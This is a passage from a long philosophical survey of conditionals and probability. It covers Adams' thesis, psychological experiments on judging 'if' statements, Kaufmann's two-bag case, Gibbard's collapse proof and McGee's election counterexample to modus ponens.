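He also thinks that this leaves room to escape the dilemma about "and". In a truth table, the value of a conjunction at each world depends only on the values of its parts there, but a rule about presuppositions could take the whole sentence into account. Under such a rule, incompatible presuppositions could cancel, so that the sentence about John presupposes nothing, while a conditional joined to a tautology could keep its presupposition.

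Nobody has yet found a general rule that produces these desired results. Schwarz concedes that the best-known theory of how presuppositions combine, Irene Heim's, doesn't. This kind of presupposition is also unusual. Someone who says "if there is a pause, there will be doom" isn't taking a pause for granted, and it would be bizarre for a listener to object that they hadn't known there would be a pause. Schwarz suspects that Lewis dropped the idea because of these two difficulties, and because he realised that it was misleading to call the resulting numbers probabilities.

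### Whether the numbers are probabilities

On the three-valued view, sentences without conditionals obey all the usual laws of probability. When sentences contain conditionals, the probability of "not X" is still 1 minus that of X. But as the forecast shows, the probability of a conjunction can then exceed that of one of its parts, and the law of total probability fails.

*Certain and Uncertain Inference* defends the first of these results by considering bets. If A is false and B is true, a bet on "if A, C" is off, but a bet on the conjunction of "if A, C" with B pays out. The second bet can therefore have a better ratio of wins to losses than the first. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's judgements followed this pattern. Anyone who wants to reserve the word "probability" for numbers that obey the standard laws can call these numbers degrees of assertability instead.

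The argument about bets depends on how much the combined bet should pay. The paper relies on a proof by McGee that anyone who prices such bets differently can be led into a sure loss. But it reports that McGee concluded the combined bet should yield a positive *partial* return. This conclusion supports Gilio and Sanfilippo's ticket, which pays the price of the bet that is off, more directly than it supports Cooper's rule, on which the ticket wins outright. If there was no pause, a bettor who bought "either it will snow or it won't, and if there is a pause, there will be doom" would expect her money back, not a full win.

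On de Finetti's table, "if there is doom, there was no pause" and "if there is no pause, there will be doom" are true at exactly the same worlds, those with doom and no pause. If valid inferences only had to preserve truth, each conditional would therefore follow from the other. But the forecaster gives the first a probability of 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95, and the second 0.50. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals Part I* (2020) finds problems with every standard definition of validity based on the table.

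*Certain and Uncertain Inference* instead ranks void between true and false. For uncertain premises, it counts an inference from one contingent sentence to another as valid only if the conclusion never ranks below the premise. The step from the 0.95 conditional to the 0.50 one then fails, because at worlds with no pause and no doom the premise is void and the conclusion is false. This test gives exactly the same results as Adams' requirement that the conclusion never be less probable than the premise, which he applied without using truth values for conditionals.

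## Whether people's judgements match conditional probability

Philosophers supplied most of the judgements that these theories are meant to fit, such as 1/3 for "if it landed low, it landed two". Psychologists have put similar questions to people with no theory to defend. In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) told participants how often each combination of p and q occurred, then asked how probable the statement "if p then q" was. An invented pack of 40 cards illustrates this design.

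| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Square | 12 | 20 | 32 |

Suppose someone draws a card at random from a pack of 40, in which six cards are round and red and two are round and blue. How likely is it that if the card is round, it is red? Six of the eight round cards are red, so the conditional probability is 0.75. Six of the 40 cards are both round and red, so the probability of the conjunction is 0.15. The material conditional is false only for the two round blue cards, so its probability is 0.95. These values are far enough apart that we can tell from a person's answer which quantity they have in mind.

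In three experiments, Evans and colleagues rejected the material conditional as an account of how people judge the probability of "if" statements. Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the probability of the conjunction. That is weaker support for Adams' thesis than Vann McGee suggested in 1989, when he wrote that it predicts people's assessments "with uncanny accuracy", a phrase that Ciardelli and Ommundsen repeat with approval.

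The conjunction answers are a puzzle for all the main theories, since none of them takes "if" to mean "and". Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, argue that people use a two-stage Ramsey test, and that this can explain both answers. Someone might go wrong partway through such a test by supposing that the card is round, finding six red ones, and then dividing by all 40 cards instead of the eight round ones. Some psychologists, who think that people reason by picturing possibilities, expect quick intuition to produce the conjunction and deliberation to produce the conditional probability.

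De Finetti's table suggests a more charitable explanation. On that table the conditional is true only if the card is round and red, so 0.15 is the right answer to "how likely is this to turn out true?" Someone who gives that answer may understand the conditional but have taken the question this way. Whichever explanation is right, the different answers seem to come from different people. *Thinking about conditionals*, a study by Evans, Handley and colleagues in which 120 participants each did three tasks, describes two qualitatively distinct groups.

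The card studies make it harder to defend the material conditional by appealing to assertability, because participants were judging how probable a statement was, not whether it would be helpful to say. Williamson can accept the results, because he thinks people judge conditionals by supposing the antecedent, regardless of what "if" means. Edgington's view, the restrictor view, the three-valued table and van Fraassen's urn all give 0.75 for the card, so experiments on simple conditionals can't distinguish between them.

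### Causes and false antecedents

A pack of cards gives people little reason to think about causes. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues used causal conditionals instead of conditionals about cards, and asked participants how probable they thought each of the four true-or-false combinations of p and q was. The three experiments, which included related counterfactuals, supported the view that people's judgements of the probability of "if p then q" match the conditional probability of q given p.

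Pfeifer and Tulkki (2017), in *Abductive, Causal, and Counterfactual Conditionals Under Incomplete Probabilistic Knowledge*, gave 80 people only some of the relevant probabilities and tested them on causal conditionals, non-causal ones, and ones that reason back to an explanation. In every condition, the most common answers treated the probability of "if A, then C" as the probability of C given A, and the next most common treated it as the probability of "A and C". This held for counterfactuals as well as indicatives, although Adams' thesis covers only indicatives.

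In two experiments, Wang and Zhu (2019, *Evidence for the Jeffrey Table*) found that people who knew a conditional's antecedent was false still rated the conditional's credibility by P(C|A). On this pattern, someone who has seen that the card is square would still give 0.75 to "if the card is round, it is red". This conflicts with the view that a conditional with a false antecedent is like a called-off bet, since there should then be nothing left to rate.

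That is the value Jeffrey's theory assigns, so the result favours an intermediate value over "void", but only weakly. Asking for a rating encourages people to give a number even if they think the bet is void. A follower of Adams can also say that participants set aside what they knew and supposed that the card was round, as they would when judging "if it had been round, it would have been red".

### Conditionals without a link

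In the invented pack, shape is evidence of colour, since 75 percent of the round cards are red but only 37.5 percent of the square ones are. Suppose we repaint some square cards so that 24 of the 32 are red. The conditional probability of red given round is still 0.75, but square cards are now just as likely to be red. By Adams' thesis, "if the card is round, it is red" is as probable as before, yet it seems to suggest a connection between shape and colour that isn't there.

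Igor Douven and Karolina Krzyżanowska think such a connection is part of what conditionals mean. On their inferential view, "if A, C" is true only if there is a good enough argument to C from A and background knowledge. The argument can be deductive, inductive or an inference to the best explanation.

Douven and Sara Verbrugge had reported evidence of this kind in 2010. They asked how *acceptable* people found conditionals, which is closer to how Lewis and Jackson understood Adams' thesis. Acceptability did not in general follow conditional probability, and the relation depended on the kind of inference connecting A with C. This is a problem for Jackson, whose account of "if" was meant to explain why assertability follows P(C|A). He could answer that people find remarks unacceptable for many reasons, but that makes the thesis about assertability harder to test.

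In 2016, Niels Skovgaard-Olsen, Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer found that people's judgements of the probability of "if A, C" match the conditional probability less closely when A is irrelevant to C. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger cite this study in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* and conclude that Adams' thesis is well supported when the antecedent is relevant to the consequent.

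A common measure of relevance is the difference that A makes to the probability of C:

P(C|A) − P(C|not A).

*New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* describes the hypothesis that this difference should be positive when people justify a conditional by a causal relation. The difference is 0.375 for the original pack and 0 for the repainted one. For the forecaster's "if there is no pause, there will be doom", it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A colleague who thinks doom is 50 percent likely with or without a pause has the same conditional probability as the forecaster, but a difference of 0. If irrelevance lowers people's confidence in conditionals, she may be less willing than the forecaster to call the conditional 50 percent likely.

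Other evidence suggests that relevance matters less. *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* compares conditionals with claims that one thing tends to cause another. In its first experiment, conditional probability and relevance each predicted whether people judged a conditional true, but relevance added nothing once the researchers controlled for conditional probability. This may be compatible with the 2016 finding, since people can usually see some link when a conditional corresponds to a causal claim. Perhaps a missing link lowers their confidence in the conditional, but a stronger link doesn't raise it.

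Critics of the inferential view reply that "if" only *suggests* a link. Someone who knows that shape has nothing to do with colour would normally just say that the card is probably red, so when a speaker mentions the shape, hearers assume she has a reason. But she can cancel the suggestion. "If the card is round, it's probably red, and if it's square, it's probably red too" describes the repainted pack well. If each half required a connection between shape and colour, both would be false.

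Researchers can test this reply by varying the wording of a conditional. "If the card is a spade, it is black" and "if the card is a spade, it is a spade or a club" are both certain for an ordinary pack, and their consequents cover the same cards. If people are less confident of the second, conditional probability can't be the reason. *Probabilistic theories of reasoning need pragmatics too* reports an experiment that similarly compared consequents using a broader term with consequents using "or". The researchers concluded that probabilistic theories need to account for what a speaker suggests as well as what she says.

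But what a statement suggests shouldn't change how probable it is. Jackson himself noted that people don't normally reject "he is poor but happy" because they see no contrast between the two. If irrelevance lowers probability judgements, a defender of Adams' thesis has to say that participants were partly rating how suitable the remark was.

The inferential view has its own difficulty with the card studies. A participant who knows how many cards of each kind are in the pack also knows how strongly being round supports being red. If the conditional is true when that support is strong enough and false otherwise, she should be certain whether it is true. But half of the participants gave the conditional probability, which for the invented pack would be 0.75. An inferentialist could say that people report the strength of the argument from A to C, not the probability that the conditional is true,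 but these participants measured that strength as P(C|A).

In Edgington's example, an informant reveals only that "A and not C" is false. The hearer can then be certain that if A, then C, without knowing of any connection between them. A defender of the view that conditionals require a connection may count the informant's news as background knowledge, which gives a valid argument from A to C. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the required connection so much that any two unrelated facts could have it.

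These doubts about the inferential view don't support the material conditional account. In *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*, Van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven argue that Williamson overlooks rival explanations of how people use conditionals, some at least as good as his, and gets some of the data wrong.

### Two conditionals joined by "and"

Theories that all assign 0.75 in the card example differ on compound sentences. In *Nonboolean Conditionals* (2023), Paolo Santorio and Alexis Wellwood collected probability judgements about sentences of the form "if A, then B, and if C, then D", and about the same sentences with "or" instead of "and" joining the two conditionals.

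An example from Ciardelli and Ommundsen shows why these sentences are useful. Someone has rolled a fair die, and a speaker says that if it landed even, it landed two, and if it landed odd, it landed one or three. This seems to mean that the die landed on one, two or three, so its probability should be 1/2. But the first conditional has a probability of 1/3, and a conjunction of ordinary propositions can't be more probable than either of its parts.

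| Theory | First half | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Van Fraassen's random draws | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Three values, de Finetti's "and" | 1/3 | 0 |
| Three values, Cooper's "and" | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gilio and Sanfilippo's "and" | 1/3 | 2/9 |

The material conditional gives the right number for the whole sentence, but only because it makes the first half too probable. Of the theories in the table, only Cooper's gives the right number for both.

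Santorio and Wellwood found that people's judgements don't fit a Boolean picture, in which "and" and "or" combine conditionals as they combine ordinary propositions. They think this challenges the standard theories and several non-standard ones, but that some three-valued theories may account for the data. The result favours Cooper's rule. But his rule also raised the probability of the forecaster's "if there is a pause, there will be doom" from 0.10 to 0.82 when she added that it will either snow or not, and it would be surprising if people's judgements did the same.

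### The equation that Lewis's proof needs

Lewis's proof depends on the update equation, P(A→C|B) = P(C|A and B). Psychologists had mostly tested the simpler equation without B. In 2013, Douven and Verbrugge tested the general version and reported that people's judgements don't obey it. If they are right, someone could accept Adams' thesis and the view that conditionals express propositions, but reject Lewis's proof because ordinary speakers don't follow the update equation. That position would fit van Fraassen's construction with an unchanged urn, on which the probability of the forecaster's conditional rises only to 0.98 when she supposes that doom will occur.

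The finding is hard to reconcile with the die example. Given that the die landed even, it seems certain that if it landed low, it landed two, as the update equation requires. The general equation is also harder to test than the simple one, because participants have to suppose B and then judge a sentence that requires them to suppose A as well. Even if people do violate the general equation, this doesn't affect Hájek's counting argument, which doesn't use the update equation.

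### Kaufmann's two bags

In *Conditioning against the grain* (2004), Stefan Kaufmann discusses a case in which people seem to follow the update equation and so violate Adams' thesis. You are about to draw a ball from one of two bags, and you think the bag is probably Y.

| | Bag X | Bag Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is the bag | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Red balls with a black spot | 9 | 1 |
| Red balls without a spot | 1 | 9 |
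| White balls | 2 | 50 |

In an informal survey, Kaufmann asked ten people whether the probability that "if you pick a red ball, it will have a black spot" should be high, fifty-fifty or low. Nine said low, and he agreed.

The conditional probability is 0.60. Ten of the 12 balls in bag X are red, but only ten of the 60 in bag Y, so a red ball would be good evidence for bag X. It would raise the probability of bag X from 0.25 to 0.625:

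P(spot|red) = 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.60.

People who answer "low" seem to leave the probabilities of the bags unchanged:

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30.

Kaufmann calls 0.30 the local probability and 0.60 the global probability. He thinks the conditional has both readings, and that people reach the global one by also inferring which bag best explains the red ball.

The local calculation uses the same two principles as Lewis's proof. It uses the update equation to set the conditional's probability given each bag to P(spot|red and that bag), then averages the results by the law of total probability. The resulting 0.30 conflicts with Adams' thesis, as Lewis's proof would lead us to expect. Kaufmann allows the update equation only for certain background facts, such as which bag you have.

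Zhao gives a more everyday example in *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals*. You are waiting for a train and are two-thirds sure that it is the weekend, when trains come every half hour and are usually empty. On weekdays they come every five minutes and are usually crowded. It seems unlikely that if a train arrives in the next five minutes, it will be crowded. But a train arriving that soon would raise the probability that it is a weekday from 1/3 to 3/4, so the conditional probability that the train will be crowded is fairly high.

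### A second reading or a mistake

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Stalnaker's Thesis*, suggests people who say "low" may be hearing the sentence as "if you *were* to pick a red ball, it would have a black spot". Picking a red ball wouldn't change which bag you had, so 0.30 is the right answer to that causal question. He thinks the intuition is much weaker in the past tense, when you have already drawn a ball without looking and consider "if you picked a red ball, it has a black spot". Ciardelli and Ommundsen also think conditionals with "will" have a second reading, to which Adams' thesis doesn't apply.

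They treat a past-tense variant differently. In it, you drew a ticket from one of two boxes, each equally likely and each holding 100 tickets. The first box had 90 red tickets, 81 of them with a dot, and the second had 10 red tickets, one with a dot. Each of the 200 tickets was equally likely to be the one you drew, and 82 of the 100 red tickets had a dot, so Ciardelli and Ommundsen think "if you drew a red ticket, it had a dot" is 82 percent likely. They think it is a mistake to answer 50 percent, the average of the two boxes' proportions, 9/10 and 1/10. On their view, people reach that answer by applying the law of total probability, which is reliable for ordinary propositions, to a sentence that doesn't obey it.

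McCutcheon (2019), in *Adams Thesis and the Local Interpretation of Conditionals*, thinks most people who say "low" in Kaufmann's case are trying to work out the conditional probability and getting it wrong. Opinion divided roughly evenly in his own informal survey about the bags. He also imagines Rose, who knows which bag you have and will name the right one with probability 0.999. The local probability of "If Rose says 'Bag X is in play', then Bag Y is in play" is 3/4, because the local calculation keeps the probability of bag Y fixed whatever Rose says. Hardly anyone would think the sentence that likely. McCutcheon infers that people use the local calculation only when they don't notice how the antecedent bears on which bag is in play.

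He tested a less extreme version on 16 calculus students. You keep drawing balls from Kaufmann's bag without replacement, and the question is whether the first red ball will have a spot. The local probability is 0.30 whether the first ball is supposed to be red or white, while the conditional probability is 0.60 given red and 0.15 given white. Five students were equally confident in both cases, as the local reading predicts. Six were more confident given a red ball, two were more confident given a white one, and three answered "does not exist". This is weak evidence against the local reading, but it is not strong evidence for Adams' thesis, since only six of the 16 students gave the order the thesis requires.

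Another of McCutcheon's examples shows that two conditionals can both have a higher local probability than their shared consequent, even when one of their antecedents must be true. With two equally likely bags of 30 red and white balls, he arranges the colours and spots so that "if I pick a red ball first, it will have a spot" and "if I pick a white ball first, it will have a spot" both have a local probability of 1/2. But the probability that the first ball will have a spot is only 11/30, and the conditional probability of a spot given either colour is also 11/30.

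To answer whether local judgements are simply a fallacy, Kaufmann described a bet whose fair price he took to be the local probability. McCutcheon found an error in the calculation. For the two bags, the bet is off unless the ball is red. At a price of 0.60, a bookie who knows the bag expects to lose 0.30 on a red ball from bag X and gain 0.50 on one from bag Y. The probability of drawing a red ball is 5/24 from bag X and 3/24 from bag Y, so the expected loss and gain cancel. Kaufmann had weighted them by 1/4 and 3/4, as if every draw would be red. With the correct weights, the fair price is 0.60, which supports Adams' thesis.

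The local probability also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In Zhao's example, you win a bet if the ruling party wins an election, the economy grows and a war ends. The conditional probability that you win the bet, given that the party wins, is about 0.68. The local probability is 0.56 if we hold fixed the probability of growth, 0.45 if we hold fixed that of the war's ending, and 0.38 if we hold fixed both. Zhao thinks each of these four answers can seem right for "If the party wins, you will win the bet", depending on what you have just learned.

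Schwarz divides the possibilities in Kaufmann's case differently, by whether you will draw a red ball from bag Y. The chance that you will is only 1/8. If you don't and the ball is red, it must come from bag X and is 90 percent likely to have a spot. Averaging over these two possibilities gives the conditional a probability of 0.80. Kaufmann replied in a comment that his account is meant to depend on the division, and that the causal structure of a case determines which divisions are allowed. His rule excludes this one, because whether you draw a red ball from bag Y depends on whether you draw a red ball at all. But Schwarz suspects that people will find "high" natural when they hear the case described his way. If they do, the causal rule doesn't explain their judgements.

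McGee's Sherlock Holmes case is harder to explain by saying that people read the conditional causally. Murdoch has drowned, apparently by accident. A man you take to be Holmes, though he may be a fraud, tells you that Brown almost certainly murdered Murdoch, and that if Brown didn't, someone else did. Since you trust Holmes, "if Brown didn't kill Murdoch, someone else did" seems very likely. But if you learned that Brown was innocent, you would suspect that the man was a fraud and go back to thinking that the death was an accident. So the probability that someone else killed Murdoch, given that Brown didn't, is low. The conditional is in the past tense, and you can find it likely without thinking that someone else would have killed Murdoch if Brown hadn't.

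Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that the reasoning from "this is probably Holmes" and "if it is Holmes, the conditional is certain" to "the conditional is probable" is invalid. In their parallel example, a fair die probably didn't land on one, since the chance that it didn't is 5/6. Given that it didn't, it is certain that if it landed on one or three, it landed on three. But before we know whether it landed on one, that conditional is only 50 percent likely.

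## Nested conditionals and McGee's case against modus ponens

The conditional "If this is Holmes, then if Brown didn't kill Murdoch, someone else did" has another conditional inside it. Combining it with "this is Holmes" to conclude that if Brown didn't kill Murdoch, someone else did seems to use modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A, C" and A to C. Modus ponens passes Adams' test for simple conditionals, but Ciardelli and Ommundsen's objection to the Holmes reasoning suggests that it may not hold for nested ones. Whether it does depends largely on import-export, the principle that "if A, then if B, C" is equivalent to "if A and B, C".

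### Supposing one thing after another

Import-export is easy to believe. In a passage quoted in Sprachlogik's *‘Two Recent Theories of Conditionals’ vs. Two Recent Theories of Conditionals* (2019), Edgington invites readers to test it on any case they like. Her own case is about a game of bridge. To say that if Mary comes, then if John can stay late, there will be a game seems equivalent to saying that if Mary comes and John can stay late, there will be a game.

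Under the Ramsey test, a forecaster judges "if there is no pause, then if safety research stalls, there will be doom" in two steps. She sets aside the worlds with a pause, then those where safety research doesn't stall. She is left with the same worlds she would have if she supposed both conditions at once. A follower of Adams can therefore measure confidence in the nested sentence by P(doom | no pause and safety research stalls), without treating the inner conditional as a proposition.

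The best-known counterexample comes from Kaufmann. A match probably won't light if struck, but someone will probably toss it unstruck into a campfire, where it will light. "If the match is struck and it will ignite, then it will ignite" is trivially true, while "if the match will ignite, then it will ignite if struck" seems doubtful. Khoo and Mandelkern (2018), in *Triviality results and the relationship between logical and natural languages*, suspect that "will ignite" changes meaning here. It can describe what sort of match this is or what happens to it at a particular time. When they fix one meaning throughout, the two sentences seem equivalent again.

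### Gibbard's collapse proof

In 1981, Allan Gibbard showed that import-export is hard to combine with modus ponens. His proof needs three main assumptions.

- Import-export holds.
- Modus ponens holds, so "if A, C" is never true when A is true and C is false. In other words, "if A, C" entails A⊃C.
- Whenever A entails C in ordinary logic, "if A, C" is a logical truth.

Gibbard gave little more than an outline. *Gibbardian Collapse and Trivalent Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2020) expands it into ten lines, and *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (McGee, 1985) has a shorter version.

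1. A⊃C and A together entail C.
2. So "if A⊃C and A, then C" is a logical truth.
3. So "if A⊃C, then if A, C" is a logical truth.
4. So A⊃C entails "if A, C".
5. "If A, C" entails A⊃C.

Line 1 is ordinary logic, and line 2 applies the third assumption to it. Line 3 uses import-export to move A into a conditional of its own. Lines 4 and 5 follow from modus ponens. The conditional and A⊃C therefore entail each other, so they are true at exactly the same worlds.

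Treating "if" as the material conditional would make "if you die tonight, you'll be alive tomorrow" true of everyone who survives the night. Gibbard rejected that result and concluded that conditionals don't express propositions. Stalnaker avoids it by giving up import-export.

Gibbard saw that one could also block the argument by supposing that the "if" inside a longer conditional might express something different from the same "if" on its own. Line 4 would then fail, because the "if A, C" at the end of line 3 wouldn't be the conditional we started with. He thought this would require a separate account of each position in which a conditional can occur, and that such a theory "would not save labor".

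Sprachlogik answers that one general rule is enough. On Kratzer's theory, each if-clause narrows the set of worlds relevant to whatever follows it, so the inner conditional automatically ranges over fewer worlds than it would alone. We should also expect this if an if-clause introduces a supposition.

### The 1980 election

Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, whom McGee describes as the other Republican in the race, was a distant third. In their notes *Triviality and Tenability*, Boylan and Mandelkern give Reagan a probability of 0.70, Carter 0.25 and Anderson 0.05.

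| Sentence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will | 0.05/0.05 | 1 |
| A Republican will win | 0.70 + 0.05 | 0.75 |
| If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will | 0.05/0.30 | 1/6 |

The nested sentence has probability 1 by import-export, because Anderson is the only Republican left once we rule out Reagan. The conclusion has probability 1/6, because Carter would probably win if Reagan lost. The argument therefore fails Adams' test, since the conclusion's uncertainty (0.83) is greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties (0.25).

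In another of McGee's cases, someone sees what looks like a large fish struggling in a distant net. She believes that the creature is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. But lungfish are rare and oddly shaped, so if the creature has lungs, it is more likely to be a porpoise.

Neither case is a problem for the material conditional. "Reagan doesn't win ⊃ Anderson wins" is true if either Republican wins, so it has a probability of 0.75, the same as "a Republican will win". McGee thinks the material conditional doesn't capture the English "if", since nobody who had seen the polls would have accepted "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will".

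These probabilities are also relevant to Gibbard's suggestion. Suppose "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" expressed the same proposition wherever it occurred, with a probability of 1/6. Its probability given a Republican victory could then be at most (1/6)/0.75, or 2/9. Yet people are certain of the nested sentence. They seem to judge the inner conditional by considering only worlds where a Republican wins.

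"Or" has a similar effect. Boylan and Mandelkern point out that "Either Carter will win, or else, if it's not Reagan, it will be Anderson" seems very probable, though a disjunction can't be more probable than the sum of its disjuncts' probabilities, which here is 0.25 + 1/6, or about 0.42. Hearers apparently interpret the conditional on the supposition that Carter doesn't win. So the shift also happens outside nested conditionals, which makes it more plausible as an explanation of McGee's case.

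### Giving up modus ponens

McGee concluded that modus ponens is reliable for simple conditionals but not for nested ones. He suggested that logicians had nearly always tested it on simple examples and generalised too quickly.

McGee revised Stalnaker's semantics so that each if-clause adds its antecedent to a list of hypotheses. We then check the final consequent at the nearest world where every hypothesis on the list is true. Suppose Reagan in fact wins. For the nested sentence, the relevant world is the nearest one where a Republican other than Reagan wins. Anderson wins there, so the sentence is true. "A Republican will win" is also true. But for "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", the relevant world is the nearest one where Reagan loses. Carter wins there, so the conclusion is false.

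On Stalnaker's original theory, the nested sentence is false if Reagan wins. The outer "if" selects the actual world, because a Republican wins there, and the inner "if" then selects the closest world where Reagan loses, which is one where Carter wins. Stalnaker therefore keeps modus ponens, but only by rejecting a sentence that everyone who knew the candidates would have accepted.

Kratzer's theory, like McGee's, makes modus ponens invalid. She had claimed to escape Gibbard's proof because, on her view, "if" doesn't join two clauses into a proposition. But Khoo showed that we can run the proof on the propositions that whole sentences express, whatever their grammar. Mandelkern reports in *Import-Export and 'And'* that Kratzer's theory avoids the collapse only by giving up modus ponens. In the nested sentence, both if-clauses restrict one silent "must", so it ranges only over worlds where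 Anderson wins. In the conclusion, it also ranges over worlds where Carter wins.

Khoo thought this consequence was acceptable because the rule still works in practice. Once people have fully accepted that a Republican will win, they have ruled out Carter, so they can say that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Mandelkern (2020) notes in *A counterexample to modus ponenses* that many responses to McGee give this reply, but argues that for counterfactuals the rule doesn't preserve even rational full acceptance. For indicatives, which are what most forecasts contain, the reply still seems good.

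### Giving up import-export

Khoo and Mandelkern accept that "if A, then if B, C" and "if A and B, C" are equivalent in English, but deny that this supports import-export as the proofs use it. In a formal proof, the inner conditional is usually assumed to express the same proposition wherever it occurs. If the English "if B, C" changes meaning when it follows another if-clause, we can't infer from speakers' judgements how that fixed proposition behaves.

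To test the formal principle, we need to keep the inner proposition fixed, which Khoo and Mandelkern do with expressions that refer back to it. We could run such a test on the election. Suppose a colleague says, "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", and we reply, "If a Republican wins, that's true". Our reply is far from certain, because the Republican who wins will probably be Reagan, and a Reagan victory doesn't show that Anderson was the runner-up. But the nested sentence, "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", is certain.

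This blocks line 3 of Gibbard's proof and the probabilistic proofs that use import-export to derive the update equation. Khoo and Mandelkern can reject import-export without claiming that anyone is mistaken about English. Their position is close to McGee's, because both allow the inner conditional to mean something different after another if-clause. McGee describes the result as a failure of modus ponens. On Khoo and Mandelkern's account, the consequent of the nested sentence doesn't mean quite the same thing as "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" on its own, so the argument only appears to have the form of modus ponens.

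They had another reason to blame import-export. In 2013 Fitelson strengthened Gibbard's result with a proof that doesn't assume modus ponens. The proof does assume that whenever "if A, C" is a logical truth, so is a weaker "logical" conditional with the same parts. McGee can reject this assumption if the weaker conditional is the material one. On his semantics, "if Reagan wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Carter will" is true whatever happens, because no world satisfies both hypotheses. The material conditional with the same parts is false if Reagan wins but Anderson would have won if Reagan hadn't.

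Mandelkern found another problem with import-export. In theories like Kratzer's, it holds when B is itself a conditional only if the second half of "A and B" is interpreted on the supposition of the first half. "Reagan will win, and if he doesn't, Anderson will" would then be true whenever Reagan wins, because supposing that he wins leaves no world in which the second half could be false. We could no longer infer the second half from the whole. McGee's semantics keeps the ordinary "and", but Mandelkern argues that, given other plausible principles, combining full import-export with ordinary "and" has absurd consequences. In separate work, Mandelkern argues that import-export also conflicts with the principle that "if A, then A" is always true.

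He recommends a limited version of import-export. But limiting it to sentences whose antecedents contain no conditionals wouldn't stop Gibbard's proof, because the proof works when A and C are ordinary sentences about the weather. Anyone who keeps the principle for those sentences still has to restrict modus ponens or let "if" change its meaning.

### Certainty without high probability

The nested sentence about the election is certain, so it adds no uncertainty to McGee's argument. The remaining step is from "Reagan or Anderson will win" to "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this inference, from "or" to "if", among those that preserve certainty but not high probability.

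To see this in the election, we can make Carter's victory less likely while keeping Reagan fourteen times as likely to win as Anderson.

| Probability that a Republican wins | Probability of "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 |

If there is even a little doubt that a Republican will win, the probability of the conclusion "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" depends on how Carter's chances compare with Anderson's. If Carter has a 0.01 probability of winning and Anderson only 0.0001, a Republican victory is 99 percent likely, but the conclusion has a probability of about 0.01.

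This explains why the inference feels compelling when we simply assume its premises and bad when we remember the polls. It doesn't explain every failure of this kind. *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens* (Yalcin 2012) concerns the rule that takes us from "if A, C" and "not C" to "not A". In its example, an urn holds 100 marbles.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 30 | 10 |
| Small | 10 | 50 |

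Someone picks a marble at random from an urn of 100 and hides it. "If the marble is big, it's likely red" is correct, because 30 of the 40 big marbles are red. "The marble is not likely red" is also correct, because only 40 of the 100 are red. Anyone who knows what is in the urn can be certain of both premises but shouldn't conclude that the marble is small, so the inference doesn't preserve even certainty.

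The cause is the same as in the election example. In the conditional, we judge "likely red" among the big marbles, and in the other premise we judge it among all of them. Yalcin credits Lewis Carroll with a similar puzzle about a nested conditional. At least one of three barbers, Allen, Brown and Carr, is always in, so if Carr is out, then if Allen is out, Brown is in. Allen never goes out without Brown, so we reject "if Allen is out, Brown is in". By modus tollens, Carr would have to be in, but he may well be out, as long as Allen is in.

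### Ambiguity and lotteries

Some philosophers think the problem in McGee's case isn't specific to nested conditionals. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024), in *Revisiting McGee’s Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argue that "a Republican" is ambiguous. In "if a Republican wins", the phrase means some Republican or other. In "a Republican will win", readers who know the polls take it to mean Reagan. They find the argument acceptable if "some Republican or other" replaces the phrase in both places.

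They also point out that saying "if Reagan doesn't win" normally implies that the speaker doesn't know whether he will. The conclusion is therefore odd to say after a remark that hearers understood to mean that Reagan will win.

Both effects may be real, but neither changes the probabilities. "Some Republican or other will win" still has a probability of 0.75, and the conclusion has a probability of 1/6. The explanation also fits the creature in the net poorly. "That creature is a fish" isn't about some particular fish the speaker has in mind, and she doesn't know whether the creature has lungs. She still shouldn't accept that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish.

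Lissia's *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* compares the election to a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. If we should believe whatever is probable enough, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose, although we know that one will win.

In Lissia's own example, Pasquale will order pizza (0.4), pasta (0.4) or roast beef (0.2), and we believe anything with a probability of at least 0.6. Even if "if" is the material conditional, we should believe "if he doesn't have pizza, he'll have pasta", which has a probability of 0.8, and "he won't have pizza", which has 0.6. But we shouldn't believe that he will have pasta, which has only 0.4. If this is right, McGee's puzzle is about the link between belief and probability, and treating "if" as the material conditional doesn't solve it.

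Lissia is right that high probability alone can't guarantee that beliefs obey modus ponens. But the loss of probability in the restaurant case is the ordinary kind Adams described. The premises' uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.4, and the conclusion's is 0.6, exactly their sum. In the election, the conclusion is far more uncertain than the premises combined. Lissia regards the change from McGee's story to the restaurant as harmless, but it removes this extra uncertainty. Raising the threshold for belief to 0.99 would make the loss in a case like Pasquale's tiny, but McGee's argument could still lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0.01.

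### How three values avoid the collapse

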